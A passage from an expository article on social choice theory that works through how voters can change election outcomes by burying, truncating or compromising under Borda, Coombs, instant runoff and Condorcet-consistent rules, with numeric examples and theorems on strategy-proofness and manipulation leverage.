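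If the three voters who rank A > C > B > D abstain instead of voting sincerely, the winner changes from B, their third choice, to A, their first. Without their ballots, D has only 10 last places, so C is eliminated first. B is eliminated next, with 23 last places, and A beats D by 27 to 15.

The other election shows a failure of monotonicity, the requirement that a winner should not lose because some voters rank that candidate higher:

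| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 11 | B > C > A |
| 11 | B > A > C |
| 10 | C > A > B |
| 10 | A > C > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |
| 1 | A > B > C |

Twenty voters rank B last, 13 rank A last and 12 rank C last. Coombs' method eliminates B, and C then beats A by 23 to 22. If the 11 voters who rank B > A > C raise C to second place, 24 voters rank A last, so A is eliminated instead. B then beats C by 23 to 22, so C loses because these voters ranked C higher.

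B was also the Condorcet winner of the sincere election, beating A by 24 to 21 and C by 23 to 22. This election is a three-candidate counterexample to Felsenthal's conjecture, in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010), that Coombs' method probably needs at least four candidates to miss a Condorcet winner.

If those 11 voters truly rank the candidates B > A > C, their change of ballot is also a successful strategy. C, whom they like least, was winning, and by moving C above A they elect B, their favorite. Coombs' method is therefore open to the roundabout kind of strategy that Grofman and Feld associate with instant runoff, as well as to the simple strategy of ranking the winner last. The simple strategy would not have helped these voters, because they already ranked C last.

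## Leaving candidates off the ballot

Voters can sometimes hurt a strong rival to their favorite candidate by leaving the rival off the ballot (truncation), without ranking anyone falsely. If a voter who prefers A to B and B to C names only A, officials cannot tell that ballot from one cast by someone who has never heard of B or C. Their rule for unranked candidates has to work for both kinds of voter, and it largely determines whether truncation helps the voter who uses it.

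### Blank places under the Borda count

If every ballot is complete, giving three candidates 3, 2 and 1 points produces the same result as giving them 2, 1 and 0, because the first scale adds one point per voter to every total. With incomplete ballots, the two scales can produce different winners. The table shows how many of A's 45 supporters must name only A to overturn B's 10-point lead in the 45-40-15 election. The last column adds ten more candidates, ranked below A, B and C on every complete ballot.

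| Treatment of unranked candidates | Points for A, B and C from a ballot naming only A | Bullet votes needed | With ten more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-1 scale, nothing for the unranked | 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2-1-0 scale, nothing for the unranked | 2, 0, 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 2-1-0 scale, remaining points shared equally | 2, ½, ½ | 21 | 2 |
| Modified Borda count | 1, 0, 0 | Never works | Never works |

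On the 3-2-1 scale, the sincere totals are A 230, B 240 and C 130. An A supporter who casts a bullet vote, listing only A, removes the 2 points that a sincere complete ballot would give B. Five bullet votes produce a tie, and six put A ahead by 230 to 228. Truncation is stronger than burying here, since a voter who submits A > C > B takes only one point from B.

On the 2-1-0 scale, a bullet vote also takes one point from B, so A needs 11 of them, as with burying. Bullet votes are safer, though, because they give C no points. When all of A's and B's supporters buried each other's candidate, C won. If they all cast bullet votes instead, B wins with 95 points to A's 90 and C's 30.

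Sharing the remaining points gives B and C half a point each. That is the average of what they would get from A > B > C and from A > C > B, so a bullet vote lowers B's score by half as much as burying B does. Twenty bullet votes produce a tie, and 21 leave B with 129.5 points to A's 130.

Under the modified Borda count, a ballot that names k candidates gives k points to the first, k − 1 to the second and so on down to 1 for the last one named. A complete ballot gives A 3 points and B 2, while a bullet vote for A gives A 1 and B 0, so A gains one point on B either way. If all 45 of A's supporters cast bullet votes, A and B each lose 90 points and B still wins, by 150 to 140.

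Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, relate these treatments to what a point measures. If unranked candidates get nothing on the 2-1-0 scale, each candidate earns a point for every candidate ranked below it, so B loses the point for C when the voter leaves both blank. Sharing the points is equivalent to counting the candidates ranked below and subtracting those ranked above. The optimistic version only subtracts a point for each candidate ranked above. B loses nothing from a bullet vote for A under this version, because A is the only candidate above B, as on a complete ballot. Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues (2012), in *Campaigns for Lazy Voters*, point out that the optimistic version is equivalent to the modified count. The two give different totals, but on any one ballot the difference is the same for every candidate.

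Kamwa (2022), in *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox*, found that under every positional rule, the optimistic treatment prevents voters from electing someone they prefer by submitting only the top part of their sincere ranking. Suppose X is winning, and voters who prefer Y cut their ballots off somewhere below Y but above X. Y keeps the same points, while X gets the points of the first empty place, which are never fewer than those of X's true place. Y therefore cannot overtake X.

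Kamwa found that the modified Borda count is also immune, but this immunity depends on the equal steps in Borda's scale. Applying the same idea to other scales is called rounding down, which *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) defines as giving the last candidate named the second-lowest value on the scale and counting up from there. If three places are worth 10, 9 and 0 points, a voter who ranks A first and B second on a complete ballot puts A one point ahead of B. Naming only A gives A 9 points and B none, so the voter has a strong incentive to truncate.

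### Emerson's case for the modified count

Peter Emerson, who runs the de Borda Institute in Northern Ireland, has argued for the modified count for more than twenty years. According to *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025), Emerson objects to giving the favorite full points on a short ballot because voters would learn to name only their first choice, and the election would turn into a plurality vote. A would then win the 45-40-15 election.

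Emerson also has a political reason for wanting voters in divided societies to rank candidates from the other community. In *An Electoral System to Consolidate a Regional, National and Continental Peace*, he recommended a count in which an "intransigent" who votes for only one option contributes only one point. In *Democracy is for everybody, not just a majority* (2026), he adds that a first preference is always worth one point more than a second, so voters never harm their favorite by adding lower preferences.

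That last claim is correct, but the incentive to complete the ballot is weaker than the drop from three points to one suggests, because the result depends on the differences between candidates' scores. If an A supporter's second choice is B, A's only serious rival, a full ballot and a ballot listing only A both give A a one-point lead over B. The short ballot reduces A's lead by a point only against C, who has no chance of winning. The penalty matters when a voter would have ranked the serious rival third or lower.

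The modified Borda count can severely penalize voters who rank only the candidate they know. Suppose 60 voters know and rank only A, while 40 rank B > C > A. Each of the 60 puts A one point ahead of B, and each of the 40 puts B two points ahead of A. B wins with 120 points to A's 100, although most voters named only A. With twelve candidates, one complete ballot with B first and A last would cancel eleven ballots naming only A.

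The example also breaks the plurality criterion, under which a candidate should not win if more ballots rank a single rival first than rank that candidate at all. Electowiki's *Borda count* lists this violation as a failing of the modified count.

If the 60 voters had filled in the other two places at random, with half putting B second and half C, A would have won by 220 points to 210. The modified count rewards people for ranking candidates they know nothing about. Fox and Bruyns object to this incentive. More than a tenth of the US ranked-choice elections in their data had over eight candidates, and they doubt that voters could rank so many without putting the last few in an arbitrary order.

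They prefer sharing the leftover points among the unranked candidates, a method they credit to the philosopher Michael Dummett. With five candidates and points from 5 to 1, a complete ballot distributes 15 points. A ballot naming three candidates distributes 12 if the unranked get nothing, 6 under the modified count, and 15 if the unranked share what is left. In the example with 60 voters who know only A, sharing gives A 220 points and B 210, the same totals as the coin tosses, and no voter has to guess.

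Giving unranked candidates no points can also produce a bad result when no one votes strategically. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) give an example with nine voters and four candidates. Four voters name only a, and the other five rank a last, with b, c and d in varying orders above. With 3 points for first place down to 0 for last, a gets 12 points and the others get 10 each, so a wins despite losing every head-to-head contest by 5 to 4. The Borda count never elects such a candidate when all ballots are complete. If each ballot's remaining points are instead split equally among its unranked candidates, b, c and d rise to 14 each and a loses.

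The political scientist Iain McLean agrees with Emerson about short ballots. In *Majority voting can be a catalyst for populism*, a review of Emerson's work, he writes that the modified count "aligns incentives appropriately", although it breaks the link between Borda points and head-to-head contests. But he regards burying as the overwhelming objection to the Borda count, and the modified count does not deter it, because voters who bury a rival submit complete ballots.

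The modified count may even push voters toward burying. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) finds this with Borda-based rules for electing committees, where giving unranked candidates no points encourages truncation and the optimistic treatment encourages longer, dishonest ballots. Voters willing to bury therefore lose little under the modified count, and much of its penalty falls on people who honestly have no view. Averaging seems better, unless the aim is Emerson's, to get voters to rank candidates they would otherwise ignore.

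### Blank places under Coombs' method

Coombs' method also needs a rule for blanks, because it counts how many voters rank each candidate last. If a ballot leaves several candidates unranked, officials can count no last-place vote from it, split one equally among those candidates, or give each of them a full one.

Take an election with 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | A > B > C |
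| 38 | A > C > B |
| 30 | B > A > C |
| 22 | C > B > A |

C has the most last-place votes and is eliminated, and B then beats A 52 to 48. Suppose three of the ten A > B > C voters name only A.

| Ballots | A's last places | B's | C's | Goes out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere and complete | 22 | 38 | 40 | C |
| Three bullet votes, no last place for blanks | 22 | 38 | 37 | B |
| Three bullet votes, one last place shared | 22 | 39.5 | 38.5 | B |
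| Three bullet votes, one for each blank | 22 | 41 | 40 | B |
| Two voters bury B instead | 22 | 40 | 38 | B |

Whenever B is eliminated first, A beats C by 78 to 22. The number of bullet votes needed to eliminate B first is the same under all three treatments, because each bullet vote changes the gap in last places between B and C by one. Depending on the treatment, a bullet vote removes a last place from C, adds one to B, or does half of each. A voter who buries B removes a full last place from C and adds a full one to B, which changes the gap by two. If C starts with G more last places than B, burying needs more than G/2 voters and bullet voting needs more than G.

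In the 45-40-15 election G is 85, so A's 45 supporters cannot win by truncating, although 43 of them can win by burying. The two-to-one ratio does not hold when A is the candidate about to be eliminated. B's last-place total must then exceed A's rather than C's, and a bullet vote that counts as a last place for every candidate left blank helps as much as burying.

The sincere rankings in this example form a majority cycle (B beats A, A beats C and C beats B), so there is no Condorcet winner for A's supporters to defeat. Truncation can also defeat a Condorcet winner. Suppose 25 voters rank B > A > C, 20 B > C > A, 11 A > B > C, 20 A > C > B, 10 C > B > A and 14 C > A > B. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 55 to 45 and C by 56 to 44. C is eliminated first, with 36 last places to B's 34 and A's 30, and B wins. If three of the 11 A > B > C voters name only A, B is eliminated first under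 all three treatments, and A beats C by 56 to 44.

Extra candidates make a bullet vote weaker still. In the five-candidate election, 26 of A's supporters could eliminate B by burying B. If they name only A, they leave B blank along with c, d and e, which closes the gap in last places between B and the minor candidates by no more than those voters' own last places had added to it. Even with 48 bullet votes, some minor candidate has more last places than B in every round before the final pair. Under the Borda count, by contrast, each extra candidate makes a bullet vote more damaging to B when unranked candidates get nothing.

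### How often truncation can succeed

Kamwa (2021) calculated how often some group of voters could gain by truncating their rankings in a large three-candidate election, assuming that every division of the electorate among the six possible rankings is equally likely. The paper, *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect...*, is an earlier version of Kamwa (2022). In the table, Coombs' method continues even if a candidate has a majority of first-place votes, and "nothing for blanks" means that each unranked candidate receives a full last-place vote.

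| Rule | Nothing for blanks | Points shared | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 37.1% | 17.8% | 0% |
| Coombs' method | 16.0% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Nanson's rule | 12.2% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Baldwin's rule | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The Borda figures use the equivalent of the 2-1-0 scale, and the 37.1 percent would be higher on the 3-2-1 scale. All the figures measure opportunities, not how often real voters would find them. Under elimination rules, the optimistic treatment does not fully prevent manipulation, because voters can still help their favorite by changing which candidate is eliminated first. In Coombs' method, this treatment means that blanks don't count as last places. Voters who leave their last choice blank therefore give that candidate no last-place votes, which can leave the sincere winner with the most.

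Kamwa's figures seem to favor counting no last places for blanks under Coombs' method, but he considers only truncation, with three candidates. In the five-candidate election, suppose the A and B supporters who are not burying name only A and B, since they know little about the others. If blanks count for no last places, the only sincere last places come from c's three supporters, and four A supporters can eliminate B by burying. If the blanks on a ballot share one last place, 26 A supporters must bury. If each blank counts as a full last place, c, d and e get at least 49 each from B's supporters, and B survives even if all 48 A supporters bury. B's supporters then only have to leave the minor candidates blank, whereas with complete ballots they had to agree on an order for them.

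## What false rankings can do under Condorcet-consistent rules

Burying works differently under a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. Suppose B is the Condorcet winner and some voters prefer A to B. They are a minority, because a majority prefers B to A, and they already rank A above B. They therefore cannot improve A's result against B by changing their ballots, so they cannot make A the Condorcet winner. They can only make B appear to lose to a third candidate and hope that the rule elects A when no candidate beats all the others.

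B can lose to C only if some voters who prefer B to C rank C above B, which is burying. With complete ballots, burying is therefore the only strategy that can defeat a sincere Condorcet winner under these rules.

Compromising works only when there is no sincere Condorcet winner, but then it is easy. Leaving exact ties aside, the winner of such an election loses head to head to some other candidate, and the majority who prefer that candidate can elect them by all ranking them first. Often far fewer voters are enough. In the majority cycle with 35 voters for A > B > C, 33 for B > C > A and 32 for C > A > B, minimax elects A, whose worst defeat is 65–35. If four of B's supporters submit C > B > A, C's worst defeat shrinks from 68–32 to 64–36, and C wins. Under the Borda count, it took six such voters.

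### How to make a false cycle

In the 45-40-15 election, B beats A by 55 to 45, and both beat C by 85 to 15. A's supporters can create a cycle by submitting false rankings.

1. Each of them who submits A > C > B moves one vote from B to C in the contest between those two. With 35 such ballots B and C tie, and with 36 C beats B by 51 to 49.
2. The other two results stay as they were. B beats A, A beats C and C now beats B, although the sincere rankings contain no cycle.
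3. Black's rule finds no Condorcet winner and turns to the Borda totals, which are 130 for A, 104 for B and 66 for C. A wins.
4. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule in effect set aside the closest of the three results. That is still C's win over B, so B survives. With 41 buriers C beats B by 56 to 44, B's 55–45 win over A becomes the closest result, and A wins.

The plan also needs B to beat C on the honest ballots. Durand gives an election where B loses to C: five voters rank B > A > C, four A > C > B and two C > A > B. A is the Condorcet winner. If B's five supporters all submit B > C > A, C beats A by 7 to 4 and still beats B by 6 to 5. C becomes the Condorcet winner on the submitted ballots, so B's supporters elect the candidate they like least.

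Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda total, is harder to exploit. If all 45 A supporters in the 45-40-15 election submit A > C > B, the totals are A 130, B 95 and C 75, so the rule eliminates C and B beats A. To eliminate B first, A's supporters have to lift C above B by giving C some of A's points. They can do this with 12 ballots of A > C > B and 29 of C > A > B. The totals become A 101, B 99 and C 100, so the rule eliminates B and A beats C by 56 to 44. At least 41 voters must submit false rankings, because B's total must fall from 140 to below the average of 100 and each voter can lower it by only one point.

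This plan is delicate because, if all 45 put B last, it needs between 21 and 34 of them to rank C first. With 19 or fewer, C is eliminated and B wins. With 36 or more, A is eliminated and C beats B by 60 to 40. Nanson's rule also uses Borda totals, but it is easier to manipulate here. If 41 of the 45 simply vote A > C > B, B gets 99 points and C gets 71. Both are below average, so Nanson's rule eliminates them together and A wins.

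### How many voters it takes

The next table shows the smallest group of A supporters that can elect A when everyone else votes sincerely. Ties go to B.

| Rule | 45-40-15 election | Five-candidate election |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 11 | 2 |
| Black | 36 | 48 |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 41 | None |
| Nanson | 41 | None |
| Baldwin | 41, using two different false ballots | None |
| Coombs | 43 | 26 |
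| Instant runoff | None | None |

(If officials take "more than half" literally, a 50–50 tie with a third candidate already costs B the status of Condorcet winner. Black's rule then needs only 35 and 47.)

In the five-candidate election, B beats A by 52 to 48. If all 48 of A's supporters rank B below c, they and c's three supporters give c a 51–49 win over B. That leaves no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule elects A on Borda points. Minimax does not elect A, because B's 51–49 loss to c is narrower than A's 52–48 loss to B, and A has no more supporters who could widen it.

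The number of minor candidates matters much less here than under the Borda count and Coombs' method. Under Black's rule, some minor candidate still has to beat or tie B head to head, so A's supporters need 48 voters in this election whether there is one minor candidate or ten.

Condorcet-consistent rules do not always need more manipulators than other rules. In the 45-40-15 election, Coombs' method needs slightly more than any Condorcet-consistent rule, and instant runoff cannot be manipulated at all. The large gap is with the Borda count, where about a quarter of A's supporters are enough, compared with 80 percent under Black's rule and 91 percent under minimax. A party could hardly get that many people to rank B last without B's supporters hearing about it.

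However, advance warning would not help B's supporters much, because they already rank B first and so cannot undo C's win over B. If at least 36 voters in each camp bury the other's candidate, C beats both A and B by majorities on the submitted ballots. Every Condorcet-consistent rule then elects C, whom 85 voters actually like least, just as the Borda count does when everyone buries.

If all 45 A supporters bury B, six C supporters can still elect B under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule by submitting B > C > A. Their votes cut C's win over B to 54–46, which is closer than B's win over A. Under Black's rule, 11 of C's supporters must do this, enough to make B the Condorcet winner again. Under the Borda count, all 15 had to help, along with 21 of B's supporters.

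Truncation does not threaten B here. If all 45 of A's supporters name only A, and blanks count for neither side, B still beats C by 40 to 15.

A better way of resolving cycles can raise the number of voters needed to manipulate the result, but it cannot remove the problem. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie show why with a three-voter example in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* Suppose the ballots are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. The rule has to elect someone, say A. Now suppose the first voter's true ranking was A > C > B. With that ballot, C would have beaten both rivals by 2 to 1. By ranking C last, the voter gets A instead. If the rule elects B or C from the cycle, the same construction works with the letters changed. So every Condorcet-consistent rule for three voters and three candidates sometimes lets one voter defeat a sincere Condorcet winner.

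### Winners whom burying cannot defeat

Durand, Mathieu and Noirie call a candidate a resistant Condorcet winner if, for any two rivals, more than half of the voters rank the candidate above both. Such a candidate wins under every Condorcet-consistent rule, and no group of voters can use false rankings to elect someone they all prefer.

To prove this, let B be resistant, and suppose voters who prefer A to B try to make B lose to C. Because B is resistant, more than half of all voters rank B above both A and C. Since they prefer B to A, none of them joins, and their sincere ballots keep B ahead of C. The same holds for every other rival, so B remains the Condorcet winner. Durand and colleagues also prove the converse. If a Condorcet winner is not resistant, at least one Condorcet-consistent rule lets some group replace that candidate with someone they prefer.

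With three candidates, each candidate has only one pair of rivals, so a resistant winner must be ranked first by a majority of voters. In the University of Fribourg example, 13 voters rank A > B > C and 8 rank B > A > C, so A is a resistant winner. Six of B's supporters could defeat A under the Borda count by submitting false rankings, but under a Condorcet-consistent rule even all eight could not.

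With more candidates the condition is less strict. Durand gives an example with nine voters and five candidates, in which one voter ranks A first and the other eight rank A second. Each of A's four rivals is ranked first by two voters. For any two rivals, five of the nine voters rank A above both, so A is resistant even though only one voter ranks A first. Instant runoff eliminates A in the first round.

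B is not resistant in either election in the table above. Only 40 voters rank B above both A and C in the 45-40-15 election, and only 49 rank B above both A and c in the five-candidate election. Black's rule is open to manipulation in both elections.

To explain why minimax resists manipulation in the second election, Durand defines a weaker condition. B is a pair-safe Condorcet winner if, for any rivals X and Y, the voters who rank B above both outnumber those who prefer X to B. Voters who prefer X to B can reduce B's votes against Y, but not below the number who rank B above both X and Y, and they cannot increase X's votes against B. If B is pair-safe, B's worst result is therefore still better than X's, and minimax does not elect X. Durand proves that a pair-safe winner is also safe under ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. In the five-candidate election, 49 voters rank B above both A and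 c, and 48 prefer A to B, so B is pair-safe by one vote. In the 45-40-15 election, the numbers are 40 and 45, so B is not pair-safe.

Baldwin's and Nanson's rules need a condition between these two, because they add up a candidate's votes in all its contests. B is in danger only if B's Borda total can fall to the average or below while A is still in the count. In the five-candidate election, A's supporters cannot push B below 52 votes against A, 49 against c, or 52 against each of d and e. B's two votes above half against A outweigh the one vote below half against c, so B stays above average in every round that includes A. Durand uses the term "set-safe Condorcet winner" for a candidate who passes this test against every rival in every possible round. B fails the test in the 45-40-15 election, where B can fall to 55 votes against A and 40 against C, a total of 95 when the average is 100.

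Under instant runoff, no group can change the result if the sincere winner is Durand's super Condorcet winner, a candidate with more than an average share of the first places in every set of remaining candidates that includes them. Instant runoff never eliminates such a candidate. B qualifies in both elections. In the 45-40-15 election, B has 40 first places when the average is 33⅓, and beats each rival one-on-one.

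| Condition | Rules under which it protects B | 45-40-15 election | Five-candidate election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | All Condorcet-consistent rules | Fails, 40 to the required 51 | Fails, 49 to the required 51 |
| Set-safe | Baldwin, Nanson | Fails | Holds |
| Pair-safe | Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | Fails, 40 to 45 | Holds, 49 to 48 |
| Super | Instant runoff | Holds | Holds |

Every resistant winner is set-safe, and every set-safe winner is pair-safe. The super condition neither implies nor follows from any of these three. In the nine-voter election, A is resistant but not super. Instant runoff elects one of A's rivals there, although at least seven of the nine voters prefer A to that rival and could elect A by ranking A first. In the 45-40-15 election, B is super but not even pair-safe. So neither kind of rule is safer in every election.

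A candidate who fails one of these tests may still be safe under a particular rule. In the eleven-voter election above, A is not pair-safe, since only four voters rank A above both rivals and five prefer B to A. Minimax still cannot be manipulated there, because B cannot beat C. But Durand found such cases uncommon in real rankings, where minimax was manipulable in nearly every election without a pair-safe winner.

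### When majority rule is strategy-proof

A false cycle is impossible if the permitted ballots always have a Condorcet winner. Economists call the rule that elects this candidate majority rule. In *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, Campbell and Kelly (2003) give what they call the folk theorem, that no coalition can manipulate majority rule if the true and submitted rankings both have a Condorcet winner.

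A coalition that prefers A to the sincere winner B already ranks A above B on its sincere ballots, so B still beats A whatever rankings its members submit. By assumption, the submitted ballots have a Condorcet winner, which cannot be A because B beats A.

Campbell and Kelly consider all elections with a Condorcet winner, an odd number of voters and at least three candidates. They prove that majority rule is the only rule on this set that can elect every candidate, is not a dictatorship and never rewards a single voter for a false ranking that leaves the election with a Condorcet winner. The Borda count can reward such a ranking.

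This result depends on the number of voters being odd. With two voters, a Condorcet winner exists only if both rank the same candidate first, so neither can change their first choice alone without leaving the permitted set. An absurd rule that always elects the first voter's second choice is therefore strategy-proof. Campbell and Kelly (2016), in *Correction to "A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule"*, fixed an error in their proof for odd numbers and noted that the claim is false for even ones. By then they had shown that, with at least four candidates, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule for any number of voters if the rule must also treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Powers and Wells (2023), in *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, settled the remaining case, with three candidates and a number of voters divisible by four.

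These theorems restrict whole elections, so a voter cannot tell whether a ballot is allowed without knowing everyone else's. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin 2020) instead restricts the rankings that each voter may hold or submit. It assumes an electorate so large that exact ties do not matter in practice. Under majority rule, no coalition of any size can then gain by submitting false rankings, provided that no three of the permitted rankings can form a majority cycle. Single-peaked rankings satisfy this condition. So do rankings in which, among any three candidates, there is one whom nobody ranks between the other two. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest Donald Trump in 2016 as an example, since voters seem to have ranked him either first or last.

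The condition that protects the Borda count from strategic voting is nearly the opposite. When there are three candidates and each comes first in at least one permitted ranking, the Borda count is strategy-proof under every tie-breaking order only if exactly three rankings are permitted and those three can form a cycle.

Dasgupta and Maskin also prove that, on any such set of rankings, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule that satisfies several further conditions. This holds even if only very small coalitions can manipulate. Most of the conditions are uncontroversial, such as treating voters equally, but one requires that the winner still win if a losing candidate withdraws. That condition alone excludes plurality and the Borda count, regardless of strategy. Campbell and Kelly's theorem doesn't require it, and seems to me the more informative result about strategy.

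The guarantee depends on restricting which rankings voters may submit. In the 45-40-15 election, A's supporters could not create a false cycle if officials rejected every ballot that ranked B, the middle candidate, last. Dasgupta and Maskin think such a restriction is plausible when citizens vote on how much of a public good to buy and each names an amount. They find it less realistic for presidential elections. Durand and colleagues cite a stronger result from Elizabeth Penn and others. If voters have single-peaked preferences but may submit any ranking, then under every nontrivial rule a single voter can manipulate at least one election.

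Dasgupta and Maskin therefore extend majority rule to ballots with cycles. When there is no Condorcet winner, they choose at random from the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. They prove that this rule is strategy-proof if the sincere rankings cannot form cycles, even when voters may submit any ranking. But they count a manipulation as successful only if no member of the coalition risks a worse result than the sincere winner. In the 45-40-15 election, 36 buriers put all three candidates in the Smith set, so each wins with probability one third. Dasgupta and Maskin treat the risk of electing C as a deterrent, but an A supporter who thinks B almost as bad as C would take that gamble. Their theorem also doesn't cover minimax or Black's rule, which elect A with certainty once enough voters bury B.

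Allowing rules to choose winners by lottery does not extend the guarantee much further. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, studied such rules, again for an odd number of voters. On elections with a Condorcet winner, the only strategy-proof rules that can elect each candidate with certainty are majority rule, dictatorships and lotteries over these. If we add elections without a Condorcet winner, and voters can move between the permitted elections through small ballot changes, majority rule no longer qualifies and only dictatorships and lotteries over them remain. The folk theorem therefore does not extend to elections in which voters can create cycles.

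### Adding a Condorcet provision to another rule

Any rule can be made Condorcet-consistent by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and using the original rule otherwise. Black's rule is the Borda count with this provision. The provision raises the number of voters A needs from 11 to 36 in the first election above and from 2 to 48 in the second. Green-Armytage and colleagues and, independently, Durand and colleagues prove that for most familiar rules, adding the provision never makes manipulation possible in an election where it was impossible before.

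The theorem assumes that a majority who know the other ballots can always elect any candidate they choose. Let X be the original rule, and suppose A wins an election under X in which no group can gain by voting falsely.

1. No majority prefers another candidate to A. If a majority preferred B, they could impose B under X, and we assumed that no group can gain.
2. Therefore no candidate other than A can be the sincere Condorcet winner. With the provision, A still wins, either as the Condorcet winner or, if exact ties leave none, as the winner under X.
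3. Now let voters who prefer B to A submit any false ballots they like. They are not a majority, and they already rank B above A, so they cannot make B the Condorcet winner.
4. If their ballots make someone else the Condorcet winner, B loses. If there is no Condorcet winner, the original rule decides, and we assumed that it does not elect B on these ballots.

The manipulation fails in every case, so the provision cannot increase the share of manipulable elections, however voters' preferences are distributed.

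Plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and Coombs' method all satisfy the majority condition. Under plurality, the majority vote for their candidate. Under the Borda count, they can cancel each minority ballot with one in the opposite order, which leaves all candidates tied, and use their remaining ballots to put their candidate ahead. Under Coombs' method, they agree on one ranking with their candidate first. Each round eliminates the lowest remaining candidate in that ranking, who has a majority of last places, unless the majority stop has already elected their candidate.

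Antiplurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, does not satisfy the condition. If 40 of 100 voters rank A last, the other 60 cannot elect A, because they have only 60 last places to split between B and C, so one of those two will get at most 30, fewer than A's 40.

Green-Armytage and colleagues use antiplurality to show that the condition is needed. In their example, 48 voters rank A > B > C, 49 rank B > C > A and 3 rank C > A > B. B wins because it has the fewest last places, 3. The 51 voters who prefer A to B cannot make A win, because A has 49 last places from the other voters and they would have to give B and C more than 49 each. The three who prefer C to B cannot make C win either, so antiplurality is immune to manipulation in this example.

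With the provision added, B still wins on the sincere ballots because they form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 97 to 3, and C beats A by 52 to 48. But if C's three supporters submit A > C > B, A beats C by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner. All three prefer A to B, so they gain from the false ranking, which they could not do under antiplurality alone.

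Durand and colleagues prove that, for most of the usual rules, the provision also makes some manipulable elections immune. If a rule fails to elect a resistant winner, a majority prefers that candidate to whoever won. Under the majority condition, those voters could impose their choice, so the election is manipulable. With the provision, the resistant winner is elected and no group can change the result. The nine-voter election is an example for instant runoff. With only three candidates, however, a resistant winner has a majority of first places, so instant runoff already elects that candidate. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that instant runoff is then manipulable in exactly the same cases with and without the provision.

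Even in those cases, the provision can change who benefits and what kind of false ballot they need. In the election from the first section, 36 voters prefer Right > Center > Left, 15 prefer Center > Right > Left, 15 prefer Center > Left > Right and 34 prefer Left > Center > Right. Instant runoff elects Right, and five Left voters can elect Center by compromising and ranking Center first. With the provision, Center wins if everyone votes sincerely, since Center beats Right by 64 to 36 and Left by 66 to 34. But 17 of Right's supporters can now submit Right > Left > Center. Left then beats Center by 51 to 49, which creates a cycle, so the original rule applies. Center is eliminated with 30 first places, and Right beats Left by 51 to 49. The election is manipulable under the theorem with or without the provision, but because 64 voters prefer Center to Right, the false ballots give most voters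 a better result under instant runoff and a worse one with the provision.

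## Worst-case theorems on the power and difficulty of a false ballot

In the examples so far, the Borda count has usually been the easiest rule to exploit, but two kinds of theorem complicate that verdict. One kind compares the effect of a false ballot with that of extra honest votes, and on this measure the Borda count does better than every Condorcet-consistent rule when voters greatly outnumber candidates. The other concerns how much computing it takes to find a false ballot that works. Both are about the worst possible election for a rule, which may be nothing like a typical one.

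### How many honest votes a false ballot is worth

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, imagine a voter who can either cast a false ballot or drive like-minded neighbors to the polls. They ask how many neighbors it takes to get a result at least as good as the best false ballot would bring. With 13 voters, their four-candidate example looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
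|---|---|
| 1 (the strategic voter) | A > B > C > D |
| 1 | D > A > B > C |
| 3 | B > C > D > A |
| 3 | C > D > A > B |
| 5 | D > C > B > A |

Under the Borda count, D wins with 27 points to C's 26, B's 17 and A's 8. If the first voter submits C > A > B > D, C gains two points and wins by 28 to 27. Extra honest ballots of A > B > C > D can also elect C, since each gives C one point and D none. One such ballot produces a tie, and two make C the winner.

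Instant runoff also elects D. A goes out first, then C, and D beats B by 9 to 4. The same false ballot again elects C, because B now goes out before C, and C beats D by 7 to 6. But neighbors are of little use here. If three of them join, B and C have the fewest first places, with three each. Should the tie-break remove C, the ballots of both B's and C's supporters end up with D, who has 12 votes in the final against A. The voter needs 12 neighbors to be sure of a better result than D, so one false ballot does the work of 12 honest ones. (A Condorcet-consistent rule would elect C from the sincere ballots, since C beats A by 11 to 2, B by 8 to 5 and D by 7 to 6.)

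Berker and colleagues call the worst-case number a rule's manipulation leverage. For elections with n voters, it is the smallest k such that adding k or more copies of a voter's sincere ballot always elects someone the voter likes at least as much as any winner they could get by casting a false ballot. Ties are broken by whichever fixed order makes the leverage largest. A leverage of zero would mean the rule is strategy-proof.

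The words "or more" matter because extra sincere ballots can give the voter a worse result. In an instant-runoff example with 27 voters and five candidates, one voter can elect their third choice by voting falsely. Two to six copies of the sincere ballot elect the voter's second choice, eight to 18 copies elect the last choice, and 20 or more elect the favorite.

| Rule | Leverage with n voters and m candidates | With 101 voters and four candidates |
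|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 50 |
| Minimax | About (m − 2)n/(m − 1) | 67 to 69 |
| Black | n − 1 | 100 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 100 |
| Antiplurality | No limit | No limit |

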